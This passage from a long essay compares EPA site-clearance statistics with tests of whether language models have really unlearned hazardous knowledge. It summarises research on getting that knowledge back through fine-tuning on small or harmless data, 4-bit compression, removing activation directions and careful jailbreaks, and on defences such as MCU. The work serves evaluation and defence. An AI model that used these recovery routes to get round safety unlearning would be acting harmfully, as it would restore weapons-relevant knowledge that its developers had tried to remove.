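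The last row of the table matters most for a regulator who depends on the owner's data. A test with few samples has little power, meaning it is unlikely to overturn a false presumption. Under Scenario A, an owner who takes too few samples is likely to fail even if the site is clean, so the owner has a reason to pay for a good survey. Under Scenario B, the owner benefits from a bad survey, and EPA warns that the regulator then has to watch closely how the survey is designed and carried out.

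Scenario B exists because Scenario A doesn't work when the limit is zero. No measurements can prove that a unit has less than no added radioactivity. In the EPA Science Advisory Board's *Review of Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual, Revision 2* (2022), outside scientists agreed that the agencies should recommend Scenario B only where Scenario A is infeasible. They also wanted a power calculation after every Scenario B survey, to prove that the survey could have detected a unit that should have failed.

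Unlearning researchers usually argue as in Scenario B, but without the power calculation. They report that a model scores close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and readers infer that the knowledge is gone. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 30 per cent, and a tester will reject the unlearning claim only if the score is significantly above 25 per cent at the usual 5 per cent level. The model passes nearly six times in ten with 157 questions and nearly nine times in ten with 20, so a developer can make passing more likely by using fewer questions.

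Under Scenario A, with a limit of 30 per cent, the same model would pass about 5 per cent of the time, however many questions the tester asked. But the regulator would have to accept a limit somewhat above guessing, because no finite test can show that a model's accuracy is exactly 25 per cent. A rule that demands no remaining knowledge forces the regulator back into Scenario B, where a weak test helps the developer, even though the rule sounds stricter than a limit of 30 per cent.

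### Three classes of ground

Survey teams do not search every part of a site equally hard. EPA sorts the areas that might hold contamination into three classes, according to the site's history and earlier surveys:

- **Class 1** areas have, or had before the clean-up, known or possible contamination above the limit. They include spill sites, burial grounds and waste stores.
- **Class 2** areas may be contaminated, but the team does not expect them to exceed the limit. The upper walls of a workshop are a typical case.
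- **Class 3** areas should have no contamination, or only a small fraction of the limit. Examples are buffer zones and office wings.

The class also affects the size of a survey unit. EPA's *What sizes does MARSSIM recommend for survey units?*, which describes the previous edition, suggests 100 square metres for a Class 1 unit in a building and 2,000 on open land. Small units stop an owner from averaging a contaminated corner with a large clean field.

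An area that exceeded the limit before the clean-up stays in Class 1 afterwards. EPA explains that clean-ups often leave some of the material behind in small, concentrated patches. The same caution seems right for unlearning. Testers should look hardest at the topics a developer has tried to remove, because a model with a low average score on them may still retain a few facts well. Neighbouring topics, such as ordinary virology, would be something like Class 2.

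But classification depends on records, which are harder to get for models. A factory's licence and operating logs show which rooms held radioactive material. A developer that trained a model on text from much of the public web may not know which topics the hazardous passages touched. To move an area from Class 1 down to Class 2, an owner needs data showing with high confidence that no single measurement would exceed the limit. A developer could seldom claim that level of confidence for any part of biology.

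### A factory floor at the limit

EPA works through the whole procedure for a company that made sealed radioactive sources between 1978 and 1993. The remaining contaminant is cobalt-60, and the limit in the example is 8,300 becquerels (atomic decays per second) per square metre. This comes to about 1,900 counts per minute above background on the survey team's counter. Because concrete is itself slightly radioactive, the team takes comparison readings in a similar building next door, called the reference area.

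The calculation for one Class 1 unit, 140 square metres of floor and lower wall, goes like this:

1. **Set the error rates.** The planners choose Scenario A, with α and β both at 0.05.
2. **Choose the gray region.** This is the range in which they tolerate more mistakes, because the true level is too close to the limit to call. It runs from half the limit, 950 counts, up to 1,900. A unit at the lower end should pass 95 per cent of the time.
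3. **Compare its width with the noise.** Earlier surveys suggest that readings in the unit vary with a standard deviation of 235 counts. Dividing 950 by 235 gives a relative shift of about 4.
4. **Calculate the number of readings.** For this test the formula is

$$N = \frac{(Z_{1-\alpha}+Z_{1-\beta})^2}{3(P_r-0.5)^2} = \frac{(1.645+1.645)^2}{3(1.000-0.5)^2} \approx 14.4$$

The value 1.645 is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which the top 5 per cent of a bell curve begins. *P_r* is the probability that a reading from a unit at the lower end of the gray region is lower than a background reading plus the limit. At a relative shift of 4, *P_r* is almost 1. The planners add 20 per cent as a margin and round up to 18 readings, nine in the unit and nine in the reference area.

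The team lays out a triangular grid from a random starting point, with points four metres apart. Ten points happen to fall inside the unit, and the team uses all of them, along with ten from the reference area.

The team compares the two sets with the Wilcoxon rank sum test, which uses the order of the readings and so doesn't require them to follow a bell curve. The team adds the limit, 1,900 counts, to every reference reading, ranks all 20 numbers from lowest to highest, and adds up the reference area's ranks. If the unit is well below the limit, the raised reference readings will take most of the high ranks. The unit passes only if their ranks sum to more than 127. A unit exactly at the limit would average about 105, and this one's sum is 99, so it fails.

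The readings average 2,185 counts in the unit and 287 in the reference area. (One passage of the example puts the unit's average at 2,433, but the ten readings in its table do not support that.) The difference is 1,898 counts, and the limit of 1,900 is itself rounded up from 1,890. Nobody could tell from these data whether the unit was slightly above or below the limit. The result depends entirely on the presumption, because the unit would have passed the same test at the same limit if the team had presumed it clean. The unit's own ranks sum to 111, which is also short of 127.

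An owner therefore has to clean to somewhat below the official limit. Given the spread in these readings, a rough calculation suggests that the unit would need to average about 110 counts, or 6 per cent, below the limit to have an even chance of passing. More samples would reduce this margin, so the owner can choose to pay for more cleaning or more measurement.

### The same logic on a four-choice test

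Suppose that a regulator adopted Scenario A for a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. This is an illustration with invented limits, and it leaves aside the other ways in which such tests mislead. The regulator presumes that the model's true accuracy is 30 per cent or more. The developer has to overturn this, and believes that the model is really guessing, at 25 per cent. For right-or-wrong answers the number of questions is approximately

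$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+1.645\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

where *p₀* is the limit and *p₁* the accuracy that the developer expects. With both error rates at 5 per cent, the answer is about 860 questions. Stricter limits need many more. The last two columns below give the chance that a model that truly guesses would pass a test of 157 questions, or one with as many questions as the biology part of WMDP:

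| Limit on accuracy | Questions needed | Chance of passing, 157 questions | Chance of passing, 1,273 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | about 860 | 38% | 99% |
| 28% | about 2,340 | 20% | 78% |
| 27% | about 5,200 | 13% | 49% |

Testing against a limit of 27 per cent would take more questions than the whole of WMDP contains. With 157 questions, a developer who had removed all the hazardous knowledge would usually fail even with a limit of 30 per cent. Developers would have good reason to object to that rule, but the remedy would be a longer test.

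Testing the model takes hundreds of questions, while the factory floor took nine readings, because the model's relative shift is much smaller. The relative shift is the gap between the expected level and the limit, divided by the standard deviation. It was 4 for the floor. Each of the model's answers is either right or wrong, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.43, and the gap is only 0.05, so the relative shift is about 0.12. EPA advises planners to keep it above 1 and notes that the number of samples needed rises dramatically below that.

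The agency suggests two ways to raise it: cleaning more thoroughly and measuring more precisely. More thorough cleaning widens the gap, but a model that is already guessing can't score any lower unless it avoids correct answers. Much of the measurement noise comes from lucky guesses, so testers can reduce it by asking open-ended questions, where a guess almost never succeeds. Suppose the limit is retaining 5 per cent of the answers, and the model actually retains 1 per cent. Showing that it is under the limit takes about 2,400 four-choice questions but only about 180 open-ended ones. Someone has to grade the open-ended answers, and grading errors would raise the number needed, but probably not to 2,400.

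In Li and colleagues' RMU results, all three models still scored above 30 per cent on biology after unlearning, so all three fail under the 30 per cent limit. The cybersecurity test has 1,987 questions, and the highest passing score on a test of that length is about 28.3 per cent. Zephyr-7B scored 28.2 per cent and just passes. Yi-34B scored 29.0 per cent and fails, because the burden of proof is on the claim of unlearning and a score that close to the limit does not show that the model's true accuracy is below 30 per cent.

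#### How low the error rates should be

The 5 per cent α in these examples is a convention. EPA tells planners to consider how harm grows with the amount left behind. Because agencies treat radiation risk as proportional to dose, a fairly high error rate at the limit may be acceptable. If harm instead jumps at some threshold, a false release can do great harm, and EPA recommends a low α. The many-step attacks discussed earlier are probably closer to the second case. Lowering α from 5 to 1 per cent raises the requirement at the 30 per cent limit from about 860 questions to about 1,265, which seems a modest burden.

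The error rate α applies to a model exactly at the limit, and it falls quickly as true accuracy rises above the limit. With 860 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 33 per cent would pass about three times in 10,000. The proportion of released models that are hazardous can still be higher than α. Suppose developers submit 100 models, of which 80 are exactly at the limit and 20 are only guessing. With both error rates at 5 per cent, about four of the 80 and 19 of the 20 would pass, so roughly one released model in six should have failed.

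A developer can produce 20 slightly different unlearned versions of a model in a short time and submit whichever scores lowest. If all 20 are at the limit, and each is tested on fresh questions with a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. A regulator would have to count every version tested or require the developer to choose one before testing.

#### What the questions are a sample of

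All these calculations assume independent random samples. On land, a grid with a random starting point comes close, because the team has a map and every square metre has an equal chance of selection. There is no comparable map of hazardous knowledge from which to draw questions. Experts wrote the WMDP questions about things they thought important, so the statistics support conclusions only about other questions of the kind those experts would write.

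Questions also overlap. If five of them depend on one published method, a model that has lost the method will tend to miss all five. With groups of five and a moderate correlation of 0.2 within each group, the effective number of questions falls by a factor of 1.8, so the number of questions required at the 30 per cent limit rises from 860 to about 1,550.

### When nothing goes wrong in testing

A red team, a group that attacks a system to test it, may try thousands of prompts and get no hazardous answer. If each attempt independently has probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After *n* attempts without a success, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is below about 3/*n*.

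Zero successes in 300 attempts supports a success rate below 1 per cent. Supporting a rate below 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000 attempts without a success, and 10⁻⁶ takes about three million. If one attempt succeeds, the tester needs about 47,000 in total to support a rate below 10⁻⁴. Li and colleagues' failed jailbreak search covered only two questions, so the exact form of the rule supports only a success rate below 78 per cent on similar questions.

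The red team's bound of 10⁻⁴ is hard to compare with the 10⁻⁴ at the top of Superfund's acceptable range, because Superfund's figure covers a person's lifetime of exposure to a site, while the red team's covers one attempt. Someone who can automate 10,000 attempts, each with a success rate of 10⁻⁴, has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. With 30,000 attempts, as many as the tester made, the chance is 95 per cent, so an attacker may succeed even if the test was done correctly.

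### The average and the worst point

This arithmetic still assumes that the attacker chooses prompts at random, as the tester does, but a real attacker searches for one that works. Suppose one phrasing in a million gets a full answer out of the model. A tester who draws 30,000 phrasings at random has a 97 per cent chance of missing every working one and correctly reporting a success rate below 10⁻⁴. An attacker who searches well, or who learns a working phrasing from someone else, still gets the answer. Random sampling can measure a model's average behaviour for ordinary users, but for misuse the worst case matters more.

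Contaminated land can also pass on average and still contain a hot spot, so the agencies don't rely on the average alone. EPA warns that missing a hot spot may lead to the release of a survey unit that exceeds the dose criteria. The survey team therefore also makes an elevated measurement comparison. It works out how large a hot spot could lie undetected between the sampling points, sets a second, higher limit for an area of that size, and compares every individual reading with that limit.

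At the factory, the area between the points was 13.9 square metres, and the second limit was 2,700 counts above background. The highest reading was 2,504 even before subtracting background, so no reading indicated a hot spot, though the unit failed on its average. The ten readings alone would be weak evidence that there was no hot spot, because a four-metre grid has only about a 23 per cent chance of hitting a circular spot two metres across. The team also scans the surface by moving a detector across it. The less sensitive of its two scanners could detect 6,000 becquerels per square metre, well under the ordinary limit of 8,300, so a hot spot that the grid missed should show up in the scan.

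Surveyors also take what EPA calls judgment measurements at places that look suspicious or lie close to known contamination. They leave these out of the statistical test because they didn't choose the locations at random, and compare each measurement with the limit instead. The same rule would suit red-teaming. A successful attack would count against the model however well it scored on average, but unsuccessful attacks would not count as extra random samples in its favour. A regulator could also treat each hazardous topic as its own survey unit, so that good results on toxins could not offset bad ones on viruses.

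Setting a separate 30 per cent limit for each of ten topics would raise the total to about 8,600 questions. The chance of at least one error also grows with the number of topics. If twelve units were each exactly at the limit and their results were independent, the chance of releasing at least one would be 46 per cent. The regulator could compensate by lowering α for each topic, but that would require still more questions.

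The hot-spot check helps much less against an attacker, mainly because it depends on a scan, and no scan can cover everything a model might be asked. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of just ten tokens. An automated attack follows one path through these prompts. It can find a hot spot, but if it finds nothing, the other prompts remain untested. EPA describes a similar difficulty with tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that scanners detect very poorly. The usual remedy for a weak scanner is to place the sampling points closer together, but for tritium the spacing could keep shrinking without end. EPA advises deciding on the smallest hot spot worth finding and an acceptable risk of missing it. Testers of models would have to do the same, and it is unclear how they would measure the size of a hot spot in knowledge.

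The higher limit for small areas is also unsuitable for models. A small hot spot on land generally gives people a smaller dose, because they spend little time on it and it holds less material. But an attacker who finds a hazardous fact in a model can retrieve it repeatedly and tell others online how to find it. The limit for individual hazardous facts would therefore have to be at least as strict as the limit for the average, and might have to be zero for a fact that completes a weapon design.

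Hot particles are a closer match than ordinary hot spots. They are tiny, often microscopic specks of highly radioactive material that can move about a site. Even for land, the standard method is weakest against such small, intense and hard-to-find hazards. The draft manual did little more than advise surveyors not to use the elevated measurement comparison when they find hot particles. The EPA Science Advisory Board found this guidance inadequate and pointed out that the health risks can differ distinctly from those of material spread thinly over a surface.

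*MARSSIM* (2026) also covers only building surfaces and surface soil, according to NRC's abstract. SC&A (2022), an NRC contractor, reviewed what agencies would need for deeper material and found several gaps, including no definition of a hot spot. At Rocky Flats, the agencies allowed the most plutonium to remain in the deeper soil. Similarly, testing a model on ordinary prompts can't establish what knowledge fine-tuning would recover, however many prompts the test includes.

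Testers can estimate how often attackers would succeed by sampling attackers instead of prompts. A regulator could recruit 30 teams from a defined group, such as graduate students in biology with a set budget and a month to work, and let each use any method it liked. If none succeeded, the rule of three would put the success rate for such teams below about 10 per cent, and each team would have been looking for the model's weakest point. The result would not cover more skilled people, and it would go out of date as attack methods improved. It would also be much less reassuring for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. At a rate of 10 per cent, a hundred such teams would produce about ten successes, and one published success could let others recover the knowledge.

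## Testing whether removed knowledge returns

A water sample shows how contaminated a well is on the day someone takes it. If pumps have been pulling clean water through the ground for years, the sample may meet the limit even though plenty of contaminant remains in nearby clay or rock. Once the pumps stop, the contaminant seeps back into the water. Engineers call this rebound, and it is why EPA wants a separate set of samples taken after treatment ends.

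An unlearned model may score close to chance only because the developer's changes suppress the knowledge without removing it. Researchers check for this with relearning tests, in which they fine-tune the model on limited data and measure how much of the knowledge returns.

### Why clean wells become contaminated again

In a pump-and-treat system, engineers pump contaminated groundwater to the surface and treat it while clean water flows in to replace it. Between 1982 and 1992, 73 per cent of clean-up agreements at Superfund sites with contaminated groundwater specified this method. For the National Research Council's *Alternatives for Ground Water Cleanup* (1994), a committee of scientists and engineers reviewed 77 sites that used it. Eight had apparently reached their clean-up goals. The committee also graded the sites by difficulty:

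| Difficulty of the site | Sites | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform ground, dissolved contaminants) | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 14 | 4 |
| 3 | 29 | 3 |
| 4 (undissolved liquids in fractured or uneven ground) | 42 | 0 |

Ten sites fell between two grades and appear in both rows. In the studies the committee drew on, the average system had started only in 1985, so some of the other 69 sites may simply have needed more time.

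Pumps can remove only contaminants dissolved in moving groundwater. The National Research Council describes several ways the rest can stay behind. Oily solvents break up into small globules that lodge between grains of soil, and other chemicals stick to the soil itself. Some molecules drift into layers of clay, where water hardly moves, and slowly drift out again when the water outside is cleaner.

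A groundwater cleanup at an IBM plant near Dayton, New Jersey, shows how convincing a temporary success can be. Two solvents had leaked from the plant's storage tanks. IBM began pumping out groundwater in 1978 and checked the results at more than 100 monitoring wells. Before treatment, the highest concentrations were 12,000 micrograms per litre of one solvent and 8,000 of the other. By 1984 both were well below 100 near the old tanks, except at one well. Consultants for IBM and for the local township agreed that more pumping would achieve little, and the state let the company stop.

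The contamination then gradually returned, and by 1990 some wells had higher concentrations than before the clean-up. Investigators attributed this to pockets of undissolved solvent, although they never observed any directly. IBM restarted a smaller system to keep the contamination from leaving the site, and the committee expected it to run indefinitely.

Later figures are not much more encouraging. The National Research Council's *Alternatives for Managing the Nation's Complex Contaminated Groundwater Sites* (2013) lists 80 facilities with contaminated groundwater that EPA had deleted from the Superfund list. The groundwater had met drinking-water limits at 37 and had not at 14. The other 29 fell into categories such as "unknown", or had clean-up goals that did not include those limits. The Council counted at least 126,000 sites across all American clean-up programmes that were still too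 contaminated to close. About 12,000 were complex, and it thought most complex sites were unlikely to meet drinking-water limits throughout the groundwater within 50 to 100 years.

### Sampling after the treatment stops

Two EPA office directors sent the agency's regional offices a two-phase procedure for judging a single monitoring well, *Transmittal of the Recommended Approach for Evaluating Completion of Groundwater Restoration* (Richardson and Cheatham, 2014). In the remediation phase, while treatment is under way, officials need at least four samples to conclude that the water has reached the limit for the first time. They then check whether the pumps still affect the well. The attainment phase has to show that the water will stay clean, so officials should not collect data for it while pumps meant to restore the water still affect the well. If concentrations are rising, they should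 keep monitoring or restart the system.

The attainment phase calls for at least eight samples and two findings. The 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the average concentration must be at or below the clean-up level, which puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the water is clean. The trend in concentration must also be flat or falling.

The procedure includes an example about trichloroethylene, a solvent with a limit of 5 micrograms per litre. Over eight samples during treatment, the concentration falls from 93 to 1.8. It then rises to 6.1 within two samples before gradually falling to 0.85. The ten attainment samples average 3.6, with an upper confidence limit of 4.63 and a falling trend, so the well passes. With only the first eight of those samples, the recommended minimum, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 5.08, and the well fails. The last two samples are evidence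 of improvement, but an owner who can keep sampling until the well passes has an advantage, so it would be safer to fix the number of samples in advance.

A WMDP score taken just after unlearning is like a solvent reading taken while contaminated groundwater is still being treated. Solvents keep moving underground, so an official can wait after treatment ends and see whether levels rebound. Waiting doesn't work for a stored model, because its weights stay the same until someone changes them. The tester has to try to bring the knowledge back, and a weak attempt can make a poor removal look permanent.

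### A relearning test with independent facts

A high score after a relearning test is ambiguous because fine-tuning can teach new material as well as restore old knowledge. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) starts from a definition of removal and presents a test designed to separate the two effects.

Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. (It was 1948.) Imagine a second world in which the answer is 1949, and a developer in each world who trains a model and then unlearns this fact. If the removal is complete, nobody can tell from the finished weights which world a model came from. Deeb and Roger write this as

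$$I(U(\theta);\,Y)=0$$

Here θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning procedure, and Y is the true answer. The symbol *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could work out from other knowledge.

No one can train a model in a second world, so in practice a tester has to estimate the information from an attacker's accuracy. A standard result called Fano's inequality makes the link. For a question with four equally likely answers,

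$$I \;\ge\; 2 - H(e) - e\log_2 3, \qquad H(e) = -e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

where *e* is the attacker's error rate and the information is in bits. If the attacker gets 60 per cent right, at least 0.4 of the 2 bits needed to identify the answer were still in the weights. At 25 per cent the bound is zero. A high score after an attack therefore proves that information remained, provided that the attacker couldn't have got the answers elsewhere. A low score proves very little, because a better attack might have done better.

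The test itself goes like this:

1. **Collect independent facts.** Knowing some of them must not help anyone guess the others. One of the data sets consists of twentieth-century events and their years.
2. **Split them at random.** Deeb and Roger made five groups of 157 facts. Four groups, 628 facts in all, form a set called T, and the fifth forms a set called V.
3. **Unlearn everything.** The developer applies the unlearning method to both T and V.
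4. **Fine-tune on T only.** This may undo whatever suppresses the facts in general, without showing the model any answer in V.
5. **Score on V.** The tester does the same with the original model and calculates the recovery rate.

A developer should look for the method that leaves the best possible attacker with the lowest score:

$$U^* = \arg\min_U \; \max_{\text{Attack}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Accuracy}_V(\text{Attack}_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta)))\big]$$

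Any real test covers only a few attacks, so it can underestimate the maximum but not overestimate it, apart from sampling error.

Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers, mainly with Llama 3 8B. They limited the loss of accuracy on the retain set to 5 per cent. They used three datasets: the historical dates, groups of MMLU subjects, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for every method on all three. Even when they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25 per cent, fine-tuning brought back much of the knowledge of dates. They also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had published.

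These results are strong evidence against the three methods. Each figure averages two runs with different choices of V, and the recovery is far larger than the margin of error on an accuracy, which is at most about 5.5 percentage points. A test of this size would be weak evidence in a developer's favour, because two runs give 314 scored questions and showing that a model is below a 30 per cent limit takes about 860.

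#### Facts added by fine-tuning

Results were very different on a data set of invented people and birth years, which Deeb and Roger taught the model by fine-tuning and then unlearned. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35 per cent for the other two methods. They suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. This is a problem for tests such as TOFU, in which a model also learns about invented authors by fine-tuning. A regulator should ask for results on facts the model learned in its original training, since those are the facts that matter for a hazardous model.

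#### What the split can miss

Fine-tuning on T works if the model suppresses many facts in the same way. Deeb and Roger tried to make this harder by training a model to suppress some people's birthdays while still giving others. The model knew 98 per cent of the birthdays before unlearning and answered 35 per cent of the forget set correctly afterwards. Fine-tuning quickly raised this to 83 per cent. However, they expect the test could fail if each fact were hidden in a separate part of the model.

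The test also doesn't work for skills. A tester can split 785 dates into independent groups but can't split the ability to write code or plan an experiment that way. Deeb and Roger had to filter WMDP because some of its questions test skills and others rely on the same information as each other. Their test can give fairly clear results for isolated facts, but these may be the less dangerous part of what a model has learned.

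### How little it takes

Deeb and Roger gave their attacker hundreds of facts from the material that the developer tried to remove. Attackers can often succeed with much less information. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, recovered most of the hazardous capabilities of RMU models by fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples. Removing specific directions from the models' activations also worked. They also found that jailbreak methods that earlier researchers had reported as ineffective against unlearning could succeed when applied carefully.

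Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested whether fine-tuning on related data that doesn't contain the answers can restore removed knowledge. In one experiment, they made a model forget the Harry Potter books, then fine-tuned it on passages that never mention Hermione Granger. The model began to give her name again when asked about her. When the unlearning was light, the attack recovered the missing names or book titles more than 70 per cent of the time. Heavier unlearning made recovery harder. More fine-tuning did not always improve recovery, and in an experiment with TOFU the success rate dropped after 40 steps.

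Hu and colleagues also tested whether models that had unlearned the WMDP material would relearn it from general text based on public articles. They checked that the text did not directly answer any test question, and removed the multiple-choice options so that the models had to write their own answers. In one published example, a grading model scored the original model's answer 8, the unlearned model's 1, and the relearned model's 8. One example can't show how often this happens, but lucky guessing among four options can't explain it.

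#### The form of the question

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that the topic of the retraining text matters less to recovery than an earlier benchmark had concluded. The benchmark's data sets differed in size, so the models had received different amounts of training. When the researchers gave every data set the same number of training steps and recorded the highest recovery during training, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, meaningless Latin filler text restored about as much knowledge as descriptions of the characters.

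To find out what else might be responsible, they made a model forget ten of TOFU's invented authors, and then tried to recover the authors' full names. One set of fine-tuning data asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. Another asked for the full names of different authors, in the same form of words as the test questions. Yoon and colleagues measured how similar two sentences were in form with

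$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

where *d* is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one sentence into the other, and the denominator is the length of the longer one. Average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the questions about different authors and 0.23 for the questions about the same authors.

The questions with similar wording restored more under all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the forget set, fine-tuning on questions about the same authors recovered nothing, however long it continued, while similarly worded questions about different authors brought the names back after a few updates. The model seems to have learned not to answer questions worded a certain way, and fine-tuning on harmless questions with that wording reversed this. This may partly explain why Deeb and Roger's attack works so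 well, since they fine-tuned on T and tested on V in the same multiple-choice format.

If a company hosts a model and lets customers fine-tune it, screening their data for virology would not catch harmless questions whose form helps restore the removed knowledge. Yoon and colleagues propose paraphrasing the forget set into many different sentence structures before unlearning, and report that this suppresses recovery from harmless data. Fine-tuning on hazardous data is a harder test. A tester who tries only one kind of fine-tuning data could easily choose one that happens not to restore the knowledge.

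### Recovery by compression

Compressing a model to 4 bits per weight can bring back unlearned knowledge without any further training, and *Forgetting That Sticks* explains why. Each compressed weight can take only sixteen values. In Llama-3.1-8B, the narrowest gap between these values is about 0.00084 for the weights in question, and existing unlearning methods changed the average weight by only 1/828 to 1/47 of that gap. If the original weights are spread evenly between the rounding points, only about 0.1 to 2 per cent of them will round to a different value after unlearning, so the compressed model will be almost the same as a compressed copy of the original.

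Measured recovery varies considerably. Models unlearned with methods that raise the loss on the forget set regained about 5 to 7 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous biology questions, while *Forgetting That Sticks* cites earlier work that found recovery of up to 83 per cent. The first figure is in points of accuracy and the second is a share of the removed knowledge, so the gap between them is smaller than it looks. Some methods appeared to survive compression, but mostly because they had barely changed the model, lowering accuracy on the forget set by only 1.6 points on average.

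Making the changes larger is difficult because a developer also wants to protect the rest of the model. If the loss on the retain set may rise by no more than ε, and the developer spreads the changes over *n* weights, *Forgetting That Sticks* derives a limit on the size of each change:

$$|\Delta\theta_i| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{n\,\bar F}}$$

where *F̄* is the average sensitivity of the retain loss to those weights. With ε at 0.02, *F̄* around 1 and all 8 billion weights in use, the limit is about 0.0000022, some 380 times too small to survive rounding. The developer would have to concentrate the changes in roughly 56,000 weights.

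*Forgetting That Sticks* proposes a method that selects parts of the model that seem to produce the hazardous answers, about 3 per cent of all weights. After unlearning, the method enlarges every change to those weights that rounding would otherwise erase. Compression then lowered accuracy on hazardous biology by a further 4 points instead of raising it. This solves the rounding problem for this type of compression, but an attacker who fine-tunes the model can change the weights by any amount.

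Testing a model after compression takes much less work than testing it after relearning, since it needs no training data and no search for good settings. Compression is also something ordinary users do. A regulator could reasonably require results for every common compressed format of an open-weight model, even from a developer who lacks the resources for an extensive relearning test.

### Defences against relearning

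Some developers have tried to build resistance to fine-tuning into the unlearning itself. RepNoise adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material, to leave less for an attacker to recover. Deeb and Roger tested a RepNoise model supplied by its creators, trying a wide range of fine-tuning settings. With the best settings, it was as accurate as the original model after fine-tuning. They note that the creators of another defence, Tampering Attack Resistance, had already found it vulnerable to a type of fine-tuning that takes less compute and trains only a small number of parameters.

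Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report the most promising recent results in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They first asked why relearning is so easy. A model's activations vary in thousands of directions, but a few dominant directions, shared by many different texts, account for most of the variation. Xiao and colleagues found that ordinary unlearning mostly changes activations along these dominant directions. Relearning often reversed more than 90 per cent of that change, but much less of the change along the minor directions.

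Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore leaves the dominant directions out of the calculation that drives the unlearning. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's split, fine-tuning on T and scoring on V. The original model scored 64.0 per cent on biology, 57.6 on cybersecurity and 68.4 on historical dates. The table gives accuracy after unlearning and after relearning. MLP Breaking pushes the output of certain layers away from its original direction, and CIR, an earlier technique, filters dominant directions out of each training update.

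| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7 → 49.8 | 28.7 → 54.6 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.0 → 48.7 | 28.8 → 53.9 | 30.8 → 54.9 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1 → 29.7 | 20.2 → 37.2 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 31.6 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

The full combination is a large improvement on RMU. After relearning, its biology score was close to chance, and its MMLU score had dropped only from 65.1 to 64.5. Most of the improvement in biology came before the researchers added MCU, which does little for RMU on its own. The combination also seems sensitive to its settings. When Xiao and colleagues removed two directions instead of eight, the biology score after relearning rose to 36.7 per cent. A developer using the method would need to test the finished model, since good results with one configuration don't necessarily carry over to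 another.

The low scores are convincing evidence only if the attack was strong, and one way to judge its strength is by its effect on a method known to be weak. Against RMU, the attack restored accuracy to about 94 per cent of the original model's on cybersecurity and dates, but only 78 per cent on biology. The attack may have been weaker on biology, so the full combination's low biology score deserves more caution than its other two. But this RMU model was also badly damaged, with an MMLU score of 45.5, and the damage could have limited how much it relearned. Xiao and colleagues leave jailbreaks and compression to future work, although both have undone other unlearning methods.

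### Removing knowledge and slowing its return

A defence can pass a relearning test by removing the knowledge or by making recovery take longer than the tester was willing to continue, and the score may be the same in both cases. If a method removes a fact completely in Deeb and Roger's sense, no attacker can extract it from the weights, whatever their resources. A method that only slows recovery leaves the information in the weights, so the protection depends on how many resources an attacker needs to recover it.

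A defence that only slows relearning can still be useful. Public-key encryption also only slows attackers, since the coded message and the public key together determine the original text. People trust it because cryptographers have studied the underlying problems for decades and can estimate how much computing an attack would need. Defences against relearning have no such history, and attackers undid RepNoise just by searching harder for good training settings.

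Xiao and colleagues' theory makes it possible to see what slowing would involve. After *t* steps of relearning, they estimate that the share of the change reversed along a direction is

$$R(t) \approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma^2 t}$$

where σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction and *c* is a constant. Suppose relearning reverses 90 per cent of the change along a dominant direction in ten steps. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same ten steps reverse only about 2 per cent, but 1,000 steps reverse 90 per cent. On this formula, moving the unlearning into minor directions multiplies the attacker's work by a large but finite factor.

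Xiao and colleagues also argue that the attacker could fail even with unlimited steps, because updates along minor directions tend to cancel out across a batch of examples. Both results rely on a simplified, linear model of training and apply to an attacker whose data shares the dominant directions of the removed material. They don't establish how much effort an attacker would need at minimum with different data or a different method. The most effort an attacker would need is still that of the easiest alternative, such as training a clean model on published papers.

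Researchers have also looked for signs of removal inside the model. *Forgetting That Sticks* proposes circuit attribution divergence, which compares how much each internal connection contributes to the hazardous answers before and after unlearning. A value near 0 means the original mechanism is intact, and a value near 1 or above suggests that unlearning has dismantled it. The paper's unlearning method scored 1.143 on hazardous biology, but a version that altered the same number of randomly chosen weights scored 0.743. A low value would be a good reason to doubt a claim of removal, but a high value shows only that something important changed, and the knowledge could still return by another route.

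Deeb and Roger recommend that developers state whether their method is supposed to remove information or make it harder to reach. A regulator could require different evidence for each claim. Any substantial recovery on V would be enough to reject a claim of removal. A developer claiming that the information is harder to reach would have to report how much data and computing power the attackers used, how many settings they tried, and how far accuracy had risen at each stage.

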